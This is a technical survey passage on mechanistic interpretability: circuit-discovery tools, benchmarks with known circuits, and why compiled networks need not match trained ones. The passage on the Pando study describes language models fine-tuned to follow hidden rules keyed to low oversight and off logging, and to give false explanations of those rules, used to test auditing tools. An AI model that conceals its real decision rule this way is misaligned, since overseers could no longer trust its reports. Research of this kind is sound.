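Most automated tools look for circuits, not single variables. They treat a transformer as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers. An edge connects two nodes if the later one reads what the earlier one wrote, and a circuit is a subset of the edges. The tools that appear most often in tests are:

- ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) works backwards from the output. It replaces what one edge carries with the value from another input, and drops the edge if the output hardly changes.
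- EAP (edge attribution patching) estimates the effect of every such replacement at once from the gradient, which is much cheaper.
- EAP-IG does the same with an average of gradients taken at several points between the two inputs.
- Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn a mask that switches off as much of the network as possible while preserving its behaviour. One version masks nodes and another masks edges.

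Some of the first tests of ACDC used Tracr models. Gupta and colleagues report that ACDC and subnetwork probing did about equally well in those early tests, which covered only a few tasks.

*TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) provides more tests, with 121 RASP programs and their compiled weights. One of the simpler programs replaces each element of a list with 0 or 1 depending on whether its position is even or odd. Thurnherr and Scheurer asked language models to write the programs, and people wrote the ones the models couldn't. Each model-written program had to run, give the right output on 1,000 inputs, pass Tracr's validator and compile, and the compiled transformer had to be right on the same 1,000 inputs. With five attempts per program, GPT-4-turbo succeeded on 57 of 101. It solved 96% of the same tasks in Python.

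Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend the collection for testing interpretability methods but not for developing them. Its weights are much sparser and simpler than those of trained transformers, so a method tuned on them might not work on any other networks.

### Training a network to keep a known circuit

Gupta and colleagues tried to build networks with both a known circuit and realistic weights. They took a transformer compiled by Tracr and trained a new one to match it internally. The new transformer has up to four attention heads per layer, while Tracr usually needs one or two. Each part of the compiled circuit has a counterpart in the same layer of the new network, and the new network's remaining parts are not assigned to the circuit.

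Their method, strict interchange intervention training, adds up three kinds of error:

- Behaviour error: without any intervention, the output is wrong.
- Interchange error: after the same swap in both networks, the new network's output differs from the compiled one's.
- Strictness error: after a swap in a spare part, the output is no longer right for the base input.

If someone trained a network this way to copy the fan controller, using the base and source inputs from the table above, the behaviour error would push its output for the base input towards 20. The interchange error would push that output towards 70 when the part assigned to "hot" takes its value from the source input. The strictness error would push it towards 20 when a spare part takes its value from the source input.

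An older version of the method had no strictness error, so spare parts could affect the output even when every swap in the assigned parts gave the right result. Suppose the rule is 3x + 2 and the assigned part computes it correctly, but one spare part adds x to the output and another subtracts x. These cancel, so the output is always right, even after a swap in the assigned part. But with a base of 1 and a source of 4, a swap in the spare part that adds x changes the output from 5 to 8. Gupta and colleagues found that networks trained by the older method had spare parts that affected the output. For later networks, they swapped a random selection of spare parts at once, so that one couldn't compensate for another.

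The resulting collection, InterpBench, has 86 small transformers. All but one come from RASP programs, 59 of them from TracrBench. Gupta and colleagues compared their method with Tracr in two ways, using ordinarily trained networks as the standard:

| Network | Difference in weights | Correlation under ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| Older interchange training | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Strict interchange training | 0.16 | 0.80 |

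The first column gives the KL divergence between the distributions of weights, which is 0 if they are identical. It was measured on only one program, which computes the fraction of "x" tokens. The correlations come from running ACDC at different settings on networks for five programs, ablating everything it rejected, and comparing how accuracy changed. Interchange training does much better than Tracr on both measures. Circuits in the interchange-trained networks were also usually harder to recover with ACDC than those in Tracr's networks.

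The answer key is less certain than Tracr's, though. The strictness error only stops a spare part's contribution from varying between inputs. The rest of the network can still rely on that contribution as a constant, which is lost when it is replaced with zero. In a network that compares the shares of opening and closing brackets so far, zeroing a typical spare part changes 75% of the outputs. Replacing a spare part's contribution with its average does little harm in any of the 16 networks Gupta and colleagues evaluated. But when they did this to all the spare parts at once, two networks kept perfect accuracy and one had no outputs within 0.05 of the correct value. They accept that the circuits may not be entirely correct, although they note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

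The training can also fail. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 30 more TracrBench programs and could use only 8. For 21 of the other 22, the trained transformer did not reproduce the program's behaviour.

### How much of the circuit the tools recover

Researchers often score circuit discovery methods by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen edge from the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On 16 InterpBench networks, Gupta and colleagues found that ACDC did best, though it was statistically indistinguishable from EAP-IG. Edge-based subnetwork probing was a close third, the node-based version was clearly worse, and plain EAP came last.

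Tan and colleagues reran the same five methods in 2026 on 16 networks with clearly different circuits. The table gives medians. For the last two columns, each method could choose no more edges than the true circuit has.

| Method | AUROC | Chosen edges that are right | True edges found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 71% | 56% |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 58% | 58% |
| EAP | 0.960 | 60% | 59% |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.855 | 50% | 47% |
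| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.848 | 50% | 36% |

The best methods miss about four in ten of the true edges, even with an AUROC of 0.96 or more. This is because true circuits are small, with a median of 5.7% of all edges, or 15 edges in a network of 262. With an AUROC of 0.95, about 12 of the 247 edges outside the circuit still rank above the average true edge, which is enough to fill most of a 15-edge circuit.

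EAP ranked last in the 2024 study but ranks well above subnetwork probing here. The two studies did not use exactly the same networks, but a change this large means the ranking on InterpBench isn't settled.

Small gradients may explain part of EAP's poor performance in the earlier study. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because the networks had been trained to perfect accuracy. The fan controller has an extreme form of this problem. When the alarm is on, the temperature is 45 degrees and the demand is 70, a slight change in temperature doesn't affect the output, so the gradient with respect to temperature is zero. A method that relies on this gradient would assign temperature no importance, even though lowering it from 45 to 20 changes the output from 70 to 20. Averaging the gradients at many temperatures between 20 and 45 would reveal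 the effect, provided that some of those temperatures fall on the ramp between 30 and 31. EAP-IG uses such averages, and it did well in both studies.

Known circuits also show that preserving behaviour is not enough to make a circuit correct, since a set of edges can reproduce the output without being the set the network was built to use. Tan and colleagues scored how well each method's circuit preserved behaviour, with 1 meaning full preservation. Edge-based subnetwork probing scored 0.95 and EAP 0.83, although EAP found more of the true edges.

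For ordinary language models, researchers can often measure only whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour. *MIB* (2025), a widely used benchmark, ranks circuit discovery methods this way, and methods based on gradients or learned masks do best. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that a version of EAP-IG has the best average. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a contest on MIB in which combining several methods worked particularly well. EAP-IG therefore does well on both kinds of test. Learned masks look better when judged by behaviour than when compared with the true circuit, which is a reason to be careful with their results on trained models.

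Known circuits can also serve as training data. Tan and colleagues trained a second neural network on 25 of them to predict which edges belong to a circuit, then applied it to the 16 new networks. Its AUROC was about 0.95, but it found only 46% of the true edges when its predicted circuits were limited to the size of the true ones.

### Tests of explanations and of hidden rules

A circuit shows which parts of a network matter, but not what they do. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave language models the correct circuits of 84 InterpBench networks. For each of the 163 parts, the models had to choose one of five roles, such as "aggregator", and describe what the part does. They also had to work out each network's overall task. The models could inspect the network, form a hypothesis, test it with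 interventions and try again.

| Model | Roles right | Description score | Tasks right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

The role scores are less impressive than they look, because 44% of the parts have the same role. The three stronger models failed more often because their experiments didn't fully test the hypothesis or their code didn't run than because they lacked good hypotheses. Without the prescribed steps, the coding agent Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15 of 31 cases. In four cases it guessed the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network, which readers can miss if the explanation is plausible.

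A different kind of tool judges whether two networks use the same algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) tested theirs on deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 once, a task with several known solutions. They wrote four RASP programs that sort the list and two that count, and used the InterpBench method to train 100 varied networks from each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.43 among the different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting. All the networks were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy alone couldn't have distinguished sorting from counting.

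Other researchers plant a known rule in a real language model by fine-tuning it. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) did this with 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Each copy learned to answer yes or no according to its own decision tree, which used one to four of ten input fields. For example, a copy might answer yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the risk is above 70. Some copies also learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and the rest learned no explanation.

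An automated auditor was then given ten inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict the model's answers to other inputs. When the model explained itself truthfully, asking it worked at least as well as any tool. When it didn't, tools based on gradients raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while sparse autoencoders (which try to split a model's internal values into readable features), circuit tracing and the logit lens (which translates internal values into words) gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that many of the unhelpful outputs showed which field the model was reading and its value, but not whether the field affected the decision. The probe for "above 60 degrees" in the fan controller also doesn't show whether what it detects affects the decision.

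We know the rule in these models but not how the weights carry it out, so we can't use them to check a proposed circuit edge by edge. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) describes a compromise in which examples of one behaviour change only a designated group of the added components during fine-tuning. Any circuit for that behaviour must therefore lie inside the group, though its exact members remain unknown.

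### A minimum bar

A poor tool can do well on Tracr's networks by exploiting their separate dimensions and many zeros. For example, a tool that only lists units whose value is always 0 or 1 would immediately find the flag e in the fan controller, but it would find nothing in a network that spreads the same flag over many units. *Tracr* suggests rotating the residual stream so that variables no longer line up with single dimensions, but still recommends treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement, not full validation.

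Failure on a test network seems more informative than success, but it is good evidence against a method only if the cause isn't peculiar to that network. *Tracr* points out that some methods might rely on features that real models have and compiled models lack. The small gradients in InterpBench could be an example, since they may have lowered EAP's score for a reason that doesn't apply to ordinary models. Gupta and colleagues call InterpBench a worst-case analysis, meaning that a method that can't find circuits there won't give faithful results in the largest language models. This is plausible, but too strong as a general rule.

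The weights of semi-synthetic networks like those in InterpBench are fairly realistic, but the circuits are still small. They have fewer than two parts on average, and in many of them a single MLP layer does the whole computation, such as squaring each number. Tan and colleagues discarded 48 of the networks because their circuits duplicated those of 8 others. Each network performs only one task, so it has too few variables to show much superposition, which is why Gupta and colleagues didn't test sparse autoencoders.

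The circuits are also unusually tidy. In InterpBench's network for the "Tom and Anna" task, a swap in a typical part of the circuit changes the answer 99% of the time, compared with an average of 2.8% in GPT-2 small. The comparison isn't quite fair, because each part in InterpBench's version is a whole layer. Still, circuits in trained models are probably more spread out and have more backups, which makes them harder to find by changing one part at a time.

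To check whether their results carried over to a trained model, Khan and colleagues asked three of the language models to describe a ten-part circuit that Meta's Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. They had worked out the reference answers themselves by intervening on Llama. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described 8 of the 10 parts correctly and GPT-5.4 described 6. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the best descriptions on the known circuits, got 1 right and 7 wrong, often because it mistook a value that merely correlated with the answer for one that caused it. This is only one circuit, but it shows that a tool's rank on known networks may not hold on trained ones.

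## From a compiled network to a trained one: what may be inferred

Suppose a trained network has learned the fan rule from examples and makes no errors. The fan controller does the same job, and we know what each of its eight units does, so it is tempting to argue from one to the other:

1. The compiled network computes the fan rule, and it uses a representation of "hot" to do so.
2. The trained network also computes the fan rule.
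3. Networks that compute the same rule use the same representations.
4. So the trained network uses a representation of "hot".

The first two premises can be true, and tests can confirm them. The third is false, and one counterexample is enough to show it.

### A second fan controller

This network follows the same rule with five units:

Layer 1: u₁ = ReLU(100a + x − 130), u₂ = ReLU(100a + x − 131), y

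Layer 2: p = ReLU(y + 100e − 100), q = ReLU(20 − 100e), with e = u₁ − u₂

Output: p + q

The flag e has no unit of its own here, because the subtraction is part of the weights of p and q. When the alarm is on, it adds 100 to the temperature, and u₁ and u₂ form the usual ramp between 30 and 31 degrees. When the alarm is off, no permitted temperature comes near 130, so both units stay at zero. The AND therefore needs no unit of its own. The network has 23 weights and biases instead of 35, and it gives the same output as the eight-unit network for every permitted input.

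| Alarm | Temperature | r₁, r₂ in the eight-unit network | u₁, u₂ in the five-unit network |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | 45 | 15, 14 | 15, 14 |
| on | 20 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| off | 45 | 15, 14 | 0, 0 |
| off | 20 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

When the alarm is off, the hidden layers of the five-unit network contain no information about the temperature. If the room is hot half the time and the alarm is independently on half the time, no probe on the network's first layer can correctly tell whether the room is hot more than 75% of the time. In the eight-unit network, a linear probe can always tell whether the room is hot.

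The interchange intervention also gives different results in the two networks. The base input has the alarm on, 20 degrees and a demand of 70, and the source has the alarm off and 34 degrees. Copying the temperature units changed the eight-unit network's output from 20 to 70. In the five-unit network, u₁ and u₂ are zero for both inputs, so copying them leaves the output at 20.

### Harmless differences and real ones

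Some differences between networks don't matter for interpretation. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) describes two: reordering the units in a layer, and rescaling a unit while adjusting its outgoing weights to compensate, as with the "late" unit in the bus network. A unit still represents "alarm on and hot" if it is in a different position or its output is ten times as large.

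Other changes preserve the function but alter the intermediate values the network computes. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) computes a ramp with two units side by side, and ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) computes the same ramp with two units one after the other. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, use this example to show that reordering, rescaling and other changes within one layer can't account for all the networks that compute a given function. They found a complete set of rewriting rules in a logic whose truth values range from 0 to 1 and whose AND and NOT have the same formulas as those for flags. Apart from some degenerate cases, two ReLU networks with inputs and outputs between 0 and 1 compute the same function exactly when these rules can turn one into the other.

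Even a recoding that loses no information can break an explanation. Suppose one network stores two flags in a layer, "hot" and "alarm", and another network stores "exactly one of hot and alarm" in place of "hot". The new pair still determines "hot". But the new flag is 1 for both the base and source inputs above, so copying it has no effect, whereas copying "hot" would turn the fan up to 70. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) uses a similar XOR to illustrate a theorem about which recodings are safe. If each concept has its own block of values, any reversible change inside a block is safe, and so is moving values around as long as we keep track of which block they belong to. Any other recoding breaks at least one possible explanation, although a particular explanation may still hold.

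Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, compared networks by how similar their hidden values are for each pair of inputs, a method also standard in neuroscience. They found networks that compute exactly the same function but whose similarities are almost uncorrelated. The two XOR formulas from earlier suggest how this can happen, at least for inputs of 0 and 1. In ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1), the hidden values are identical for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). In ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a), those two inputs activate different units, and the hidden values are identical for (0, 0) and (1, 1) instead.

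For networks with one hidden layer, Theiss and colleagues traced a broad class of such differences to three operations: rescaling units, duplicating them, and adding units that have no net effect on the output. For example, the five-unit network could have an idle unit that copies the temperature but has outgoing weights of zero, like the route-number unit in the bus network. A probe could then detect "hot" perfectly. If the idle unit multiplied the temperature by 100, it would also dominate any comparison of hidden values. Larger networks can have more idle units.

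Under certain conditions, the ambiguity disappears if the network has the smallest weights that can compute its function. Such a network has no idle units, because they would add to the total size of the weights. Minimizing the weights also fixes their scale. A unit with an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 100 has squared weights that sum to 10,001, but rescaling both to 10 reduces the sum to 200. Training with a penalty on large weights moves the network toward this minimum but may not reach it.

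A narrower version of the third premise sometimes holds. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) shows that, for suitable architectures, a sizeable set of weight settings can be changed without altering the network's function only by reordering and rescaling units. If a compiled network has such weights, a trained network with the same architecture that computes the same function on all real-valued inputs must match it unit for unit. But researchers rarely know a trained network's function on all such inputs, and the trained network is usually much larger than the compiled one.

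Some facts about the representation do follow from the rule alone. If two inputs produce the same values throughout a layer, and no connection skips that layer, they must also produce the same output. Such a layer must therefore distinguish any two inputs that need different outputs. The fan rule requires different outputs for 20 and 45 degrees when the alarm is on and the demand is 70, so every such layer in any network for the rule must distinguish them. When the alarm is off, the output is always 20, so no layer has to preserve the temperature. The first layer of the eight-unit network preserves it anyway, but only because the designer computed "hot" before checking the alarm.

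### What a construction does establish

A compiled network proves that a network of its size can compute a particular function. The eight-unit controller shows that eight units are enough for the fan rule, and the five-unit controller shows that five are enough. Neither rules out a smaller network. Such a proof is useful if someone doubts that a network of some size could carry out an algorithm, but it doesn't show that a trained network of that size uses the algorithm.

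A compiled network also provides a precise hypothesis. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend treating even the choice of what to look for, such as a single unit or a whole circuit, as a hypothesis. They also warn that switching off a part may change the output without revealing what it does, especially since later parts sometimes compensate for the damage. To find a part's role, they suggest stating the operation it is supposed to perform and predicting which later values should change and which should not.

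The two fan controllers make such predictions. Suppose a researcher has found a group of units in the trained network that seems to represent heat, and copies their values from a source run into a base run with a demand of 70. If the trained network works like one of the controllers, the output should be:

| Base | Source | Eight-unit design | Five-unit design |
|---|---|---|---|
| alarm on, 20 degrees | alarm on, 45 degrees | 70 | 70 |
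| alarm on, 45 degrees | alarm off, 20 degrees | 20 | 20 |
| alarm on, 20 degrees | alarm off, 34 degrees | 70 | 20 |
| alarm off, 45 degrees | alarm on, 45 degrees | 20 | 70 |

The predictions differ only when the source is hot and the two inputs have different alarm settings. This happens in one pair in four with the same mix of inputs as before. The wrong design would therefore predict 75% of random swaps correctly, and all of them if the researcher tested only with the alarm on. Building both networks first shows which swaps can distinguish the two designs.

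A construction cannot show that training would arrive at the same weights, or that those weights are typical of networks that compute the function. Designers choose layouts that are easy to reason about, and gradient descent does not select for this. The hypothesis may still be partly right. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a task with two pairs of objects, in which the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. It gives a ReLU network with hand-set weights for this task. Two units are dedicated to whether the first pair matches. They compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which are both zero only if the objects are the same. Two other units do the same for the second pair.

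Geiger and others had earlier looked for the same algorithm in a trained network and found no group of units that played this role. They found the algorithm after applying a rotation, which replaces a layer's values with weighted sums of them without losing information. On this evidence, the trained network compared the pairs in the same order as the hand-built one but spread each result over many units.

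### When several explanations pass

We can safely conclude that a network uses a hypothesized algorithm only if that hypothesis passes all the tests and no incompatible hypothesis does. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can single out one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense.

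Researchers trained a network to compute XOR, with two hidden layers of three units each so that it was small enough to search exhaustively. They first deleted parts of the network in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. Then they labelled the units in each circuit with logic gates in every way consistent with the units' values, which gave an average of 536 labellings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. They also started with two candidate formulas for XOR and looked for places in the network where the steps of each formula passed every interchange test. They found 159, including some for each formula.

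As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpretations of circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of places where an algorithm fitted rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such place. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates, perhaps because it left the network less spare capacity.

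These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement, because a circuit with one unnecessary connection counts as a different circuit, though few researchers would call it a different explanation. But different formulas also passed, which is harder to dismiss.

A network can use two algorithms at once. Suppose a network computes both XOR formulas above, adds the results, and answers yes if the sum is above 0.5. The sum is 0 or 2. If either formula is deleted, the sum is 0 or 1, and every answer is still right. Each formula is a perfect circuit with two units, so preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help choose between them. The network uses both, which can be detected by measuring the sum instead of only the final answer. When the answer is yes, deleting either formula lowers the sum from 2 to 1.

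*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination and recommends more varied interventions as the main remedy. It distinguishes this from underspecification, where the explanations are so flexible that many fit the same observations, and the main remedy is to restrict what counts as an explanation. Asking fewer questions can't help in either case, since any explanation that fits all the answers also fits any subset of them.

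### A map that does the computing

Flexibility becomes a serious problem once researchers allow representations spread across many units. They then need an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's values into new coordinates, with one group of coordinates for each variable of the algorithm. An interchange intervention converts the values, swaps one group, and converts them back. The rotation in the matching task was such a map.

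Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function, however complicated. They proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs produce different values in every layer.
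- Every layer can take values that lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The five-unit fan controller can show how this works. By itself it violates the second assumption, because with the alarm off its hidden values are the same at 20 and 34 degrees. No map can extract a difference that isn't there, so the eight-unit algorithm, with its separate "hot", can't fit. Now add two idle units to the first layer that copy a and x and have outgoing weights of zero, and use this map:

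v₁ = u₁ − ReLU(100a + x − 130)

v₂ = u₂ − ReLU(100a + x − 131)

The other three values, y, a and x, stay as they are. The map is reversible, since adding the subtracted terms back restores u₁ and u₂. For any real input, v₁ and v₂ are zero.

With x as the coordinate for "hot", repeating the swap from 34 degrees with the alarm off into 20 degrees with the alarm on sets x to 34 and leaves a at 1. Converting back gives u₁ = ReLU(100 + 34 − 130) = 4 and u₂ = 3, so the output is 70. This swap and all the others match the eight-unit algorithm's predictions. Yet the network never uses its copy of x. The map read the temperature from an idle unit, combined it with the alarm, and wrote the result into the units that affect the output.

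Sutter and colleagues also showed that a computer can learn such maps. They tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on the "Tom and Anna" type of task, using an algorithm whose single intermediate variable is which of the two names comes first in the second part of the sentence. With a flexible map, the algorithm passed 100% of interchange tests on models with random weights, which can't do the task. In a model with 410 million parameters, the most flexible map they tried scored almost perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. With linear maps, which here amount to rotations, the score roughly followed the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

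### Restricting the map

The obvious response is to allow only linear maps. In the fan example, this is enough to exclude the false explanation. A swap after a rotation changes the base values by an amount that depends only on the difference between source and base. Consider two swaps, both with a demand of 70, from a source with the alarm off into a base with the alarm on:

| Base temperature | Source temperature | Output the eight-unit algorithm predicts |
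|---|---|---|
| 20 | 34 | 70 |
| 10 | 24 | 20 |

In both rows, the difference is 14 degrees and one alarm setting, and u₁ and u₂ start at zero. Any rotation therefore changes the relevant units by the same amount in both rows and gives the same output, so it must get at least one swap wrong. The real eight-unit network passes without a map.

But limiting researchers to linear maps assumes that networks store their variables linearly, so the tests can't be evidence for that assumption. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly nonlinear way, although they knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable like that. Linear maps can also be too flexible. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task. They see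 no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow, which is the dilemma their title refers to.

Repeating an analysis on a network with random weights helps to catch the worst cases. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends doing this and reporting how much better the trained network does. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The flexible maps would clearly fail the comparison with random weights.

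A map can also be checked on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on some names and tested it on others, its score fell sharply. Geiger and colleagues focus on this in their reply. They accept that any network implements any algorithm in a minimal sense if the maps are unrestricted, because each map gives a way to control the network. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in untested situations, and contrived maps are unlikely to do that.

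This works for the fan controller. Suppose a faulty thermometer reports 140 degrees while the alarm is off and the demand is 70. The eight-unit algorithm predicts a speed of 20. In the five-unit network, u₁ is 10 and u₂ is 9, so e is 1 and the fan runs at 70. The false explanation passed every interchange test on permitted inputs, but someone relying on it here would be wrong about the fan's speed.

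### Comparing sets of networks

Another approach is to compare many networks that are known to share an algorithm, so that incidental differences between them average out. Sun and Toneva base their measure, congruity, on this idea. With it, researchers can tell whether two networks share an algorithm without first working out what the algorithm is.

Congruity measures whether networks A and B appear to share an algorithm. The method starts by making variants of each network that preserve its algorithm. It then measures how well a linear function can predict one network's hidden values from another's, and uses this to check whether A is closer to one of its own variants than to B. It repeats this comparison many times, from both A's side and B's. If A and B share an algorithm, B is in effect another variant of A, so the variant should be closer about half the time. If they don't, the variant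 should nearly always be closer. Congruity is 1 − |2w − 1|, where w is the share of comparisons in which the variant is closer. It is 1 for an even split and 0 if the variant is always closer.

By this formula, the earlier score of 0.43 among networks that sort in different ways means that the variant won about 79% of comparisons. The score of 0.01 between networks that sort and networks that count means that it won about 99.5%. Congruity can therefore show that two ways of sorting a list are different but related, which a yes-or-no test would miss.

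Unlike these networks, ordinary language models have no known algorithm. Sun and Toneva made variants of GPT-2 and Pythia models by changing only parts outside the published circuits for the "Tom and Anna" task. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia. But the families also differ in training data and architecture, which could reduce congruity even if the algorithm were the same. The method also depends on the published circuits being accurate, and the one for GPT-2 small is imperfect.

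The variants of the sorting and counting networks came from InterpBench's training method, so they may cover only a small part of the ways ordinary training could implement the same algorithm. If a trained network had low congruity with every compiled candidate, it might be using an algorithm nobody had thought of, or a familiar one in a form the variants don't include.

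## What training finds when the rule is known

For a few small tasks, we have both a working construction and trained networks whose internals researchers have examined. The tasks are artificial, but they show how much a trained network can differ from the construction. Training was much more constrained in some of these tasks than in others, and we begin with one where it was tightly constrained.

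### Squeezing a compiled program

In one experiment, *Tracr* used gradient descent to train a single matrix and kept all the other weights frozen. A compiled transformer gives each variable its own dimensions of the residual stream. The matrix compresses these into fewer dimensions whenever a layer writes, and expands them again whenever a layer reads. It was trained to make the compressed model match the compiled model's final output and the output of every layer.

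Training shrank the program that computes the fraction of "x" tokens from 14 dimensions to 6 without making it worse, but below 6 it began to fail. In the 8-dimensional version, the flag for the token "x" and the variables "is_x" and "frac_prevs" mostly have their own dimensions. The flags for the other letters, which the program never needs, are gone. The flags for the positions overlap, which is called superposition. One would expect it there, because only one position flag is on at a time and so the overlap does little harm. "is_x" also overlaps somewhat with the flag for the token "x", which carries nearly the same information.

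With the sorting program, however, the squeezed model's layer outputs differed from the compiled model's, even though it sorted almost perfectly. Their average similarity stayed at around 0.8, where 1 would mean that they point in the same direction. The difference comes from the variable that holds each number's place in the sorted list. The compiled model uses one flag per place, so it represents the third of five places as 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, while the squeezed model seems to store the number 3 in a single dimension.

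Both encodings contain the same information, but someone studying the network can't read them in the same way. A weighted sum of the flags can pick out the third place and ignore the rest, whereas any weighted sum of the single number rises or falls steadily from the first place to the last, so no direction represents "third". Training made this change despite a penalty for departing from the original layers, so the compiler's labels no longer describe the network exactly.

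### The Game of Life in three units

Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that are alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Let n be the number of live neighbours and c be 1 if the cell itself is alive. The sum z = 2n + c is 5, 6 or 7 exactly when the cell should be alive at the next step, so three units are enough:

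low = ReLU(5 − z)

high = ReLU(z − 7)

next = ReLU(1 − low − high)

| Live neighbours n | Cell c | z | low | high | next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A convolutional network applies the same units at every cell. The first two units each have nine weights and a bias, and the third has two weights and a bias. That makes 23 parameters, the same as in the minimal network that *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024) describes.

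Gradient descent rarely finds such a network. In *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life*, Springer and Kenyon (2020) trained networks of about the minimal size, and only 3 of 64 runs learned the rule. The networks had to be three times as large before more than half of the runs succeeded. Flipping the sign of a single weight could make a run fail. Minimal networks succeeded much more often when the training boards had one particular density of live cells.

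Springer and Kenyon connect this to the lottery ticket hypothesis. On this view, a large network starts out with many small subnetworks inside it, and training succeeds if one of them happens to have good initial weights. A minimal network has only one ticket. The flat part of ReLU probably makes things worse, because training can't start if the initial weights keep "next" at zero for every board. *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics* (2026) reports that a different type of unit makes the rule much easier to learn, so part of the difficulty lies in ReLU and not in the rule. (The architectures that language models designed for Lehmann's games were just as hard to train from scratch, with a success rate of 1%.)

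With a larger network, training can find the rule exactly. *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* (2025) describes a network of trainable logic gates that learned the Game of Life perfectly and also ran it correctly on a larger grid than it was trained on. Of its 3,199 gates, 336 did something other than pass a value on. A person would be unlikely to design such a circuit, though comparing its 336 gates with 3 units isn't fair, because a logic gate does much less than a unit that adds up nine cells.

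### Modules that are on in all contexts but one

To make a network behave differently in three contexts, a designer would probably build three modules and gate them so that only the one for the current context is active. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) worked out what gradient descent does with a task like this in *Make Haste Slowly*.

The input is a flag for an object and a flag for one of three contexts. The output lists the object's properties. Some properties are the same in every context. The rest fall into three blocks, each of which applies in one context and must be zero in the other two. The network had one hidden layer, with more ReLU units than it needed, and its initial weights were small. Nothing in the training favoured or penalized separate modules.

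No unit in the trained network was specific to one context. Some units were on for every input, and the others formed three groups that were each on in two contexts:

| Context | Common units | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | off | on | on |
| 2 | on | on | off | on |
| 3 | on | on | on | off |

Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity. The network can still tell the contexts apart. If each group were a single flag, "common minus A" would be 1 in context 1 and 0 in the others. But a tool that looks for units that are on only in context 1 would find none, and its user might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't represent the context. With four or five contexts, each group was on in all but one.

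This happens because a group that is on in two contexts learns from twice as many examples as a group that is on in one, so it reduces the error faster. Jarvis and colleagues modelled each group as a small linear network trained only on the examples for which it is on. The model's predictions matched the real network's error throughout training, while a version with one module per context learned more slowly and didn't match. They also proved that no other gating pattern available to a single hidden layer learns this task faster, although the last step of the proof compares the two remaining candidates by simulation.

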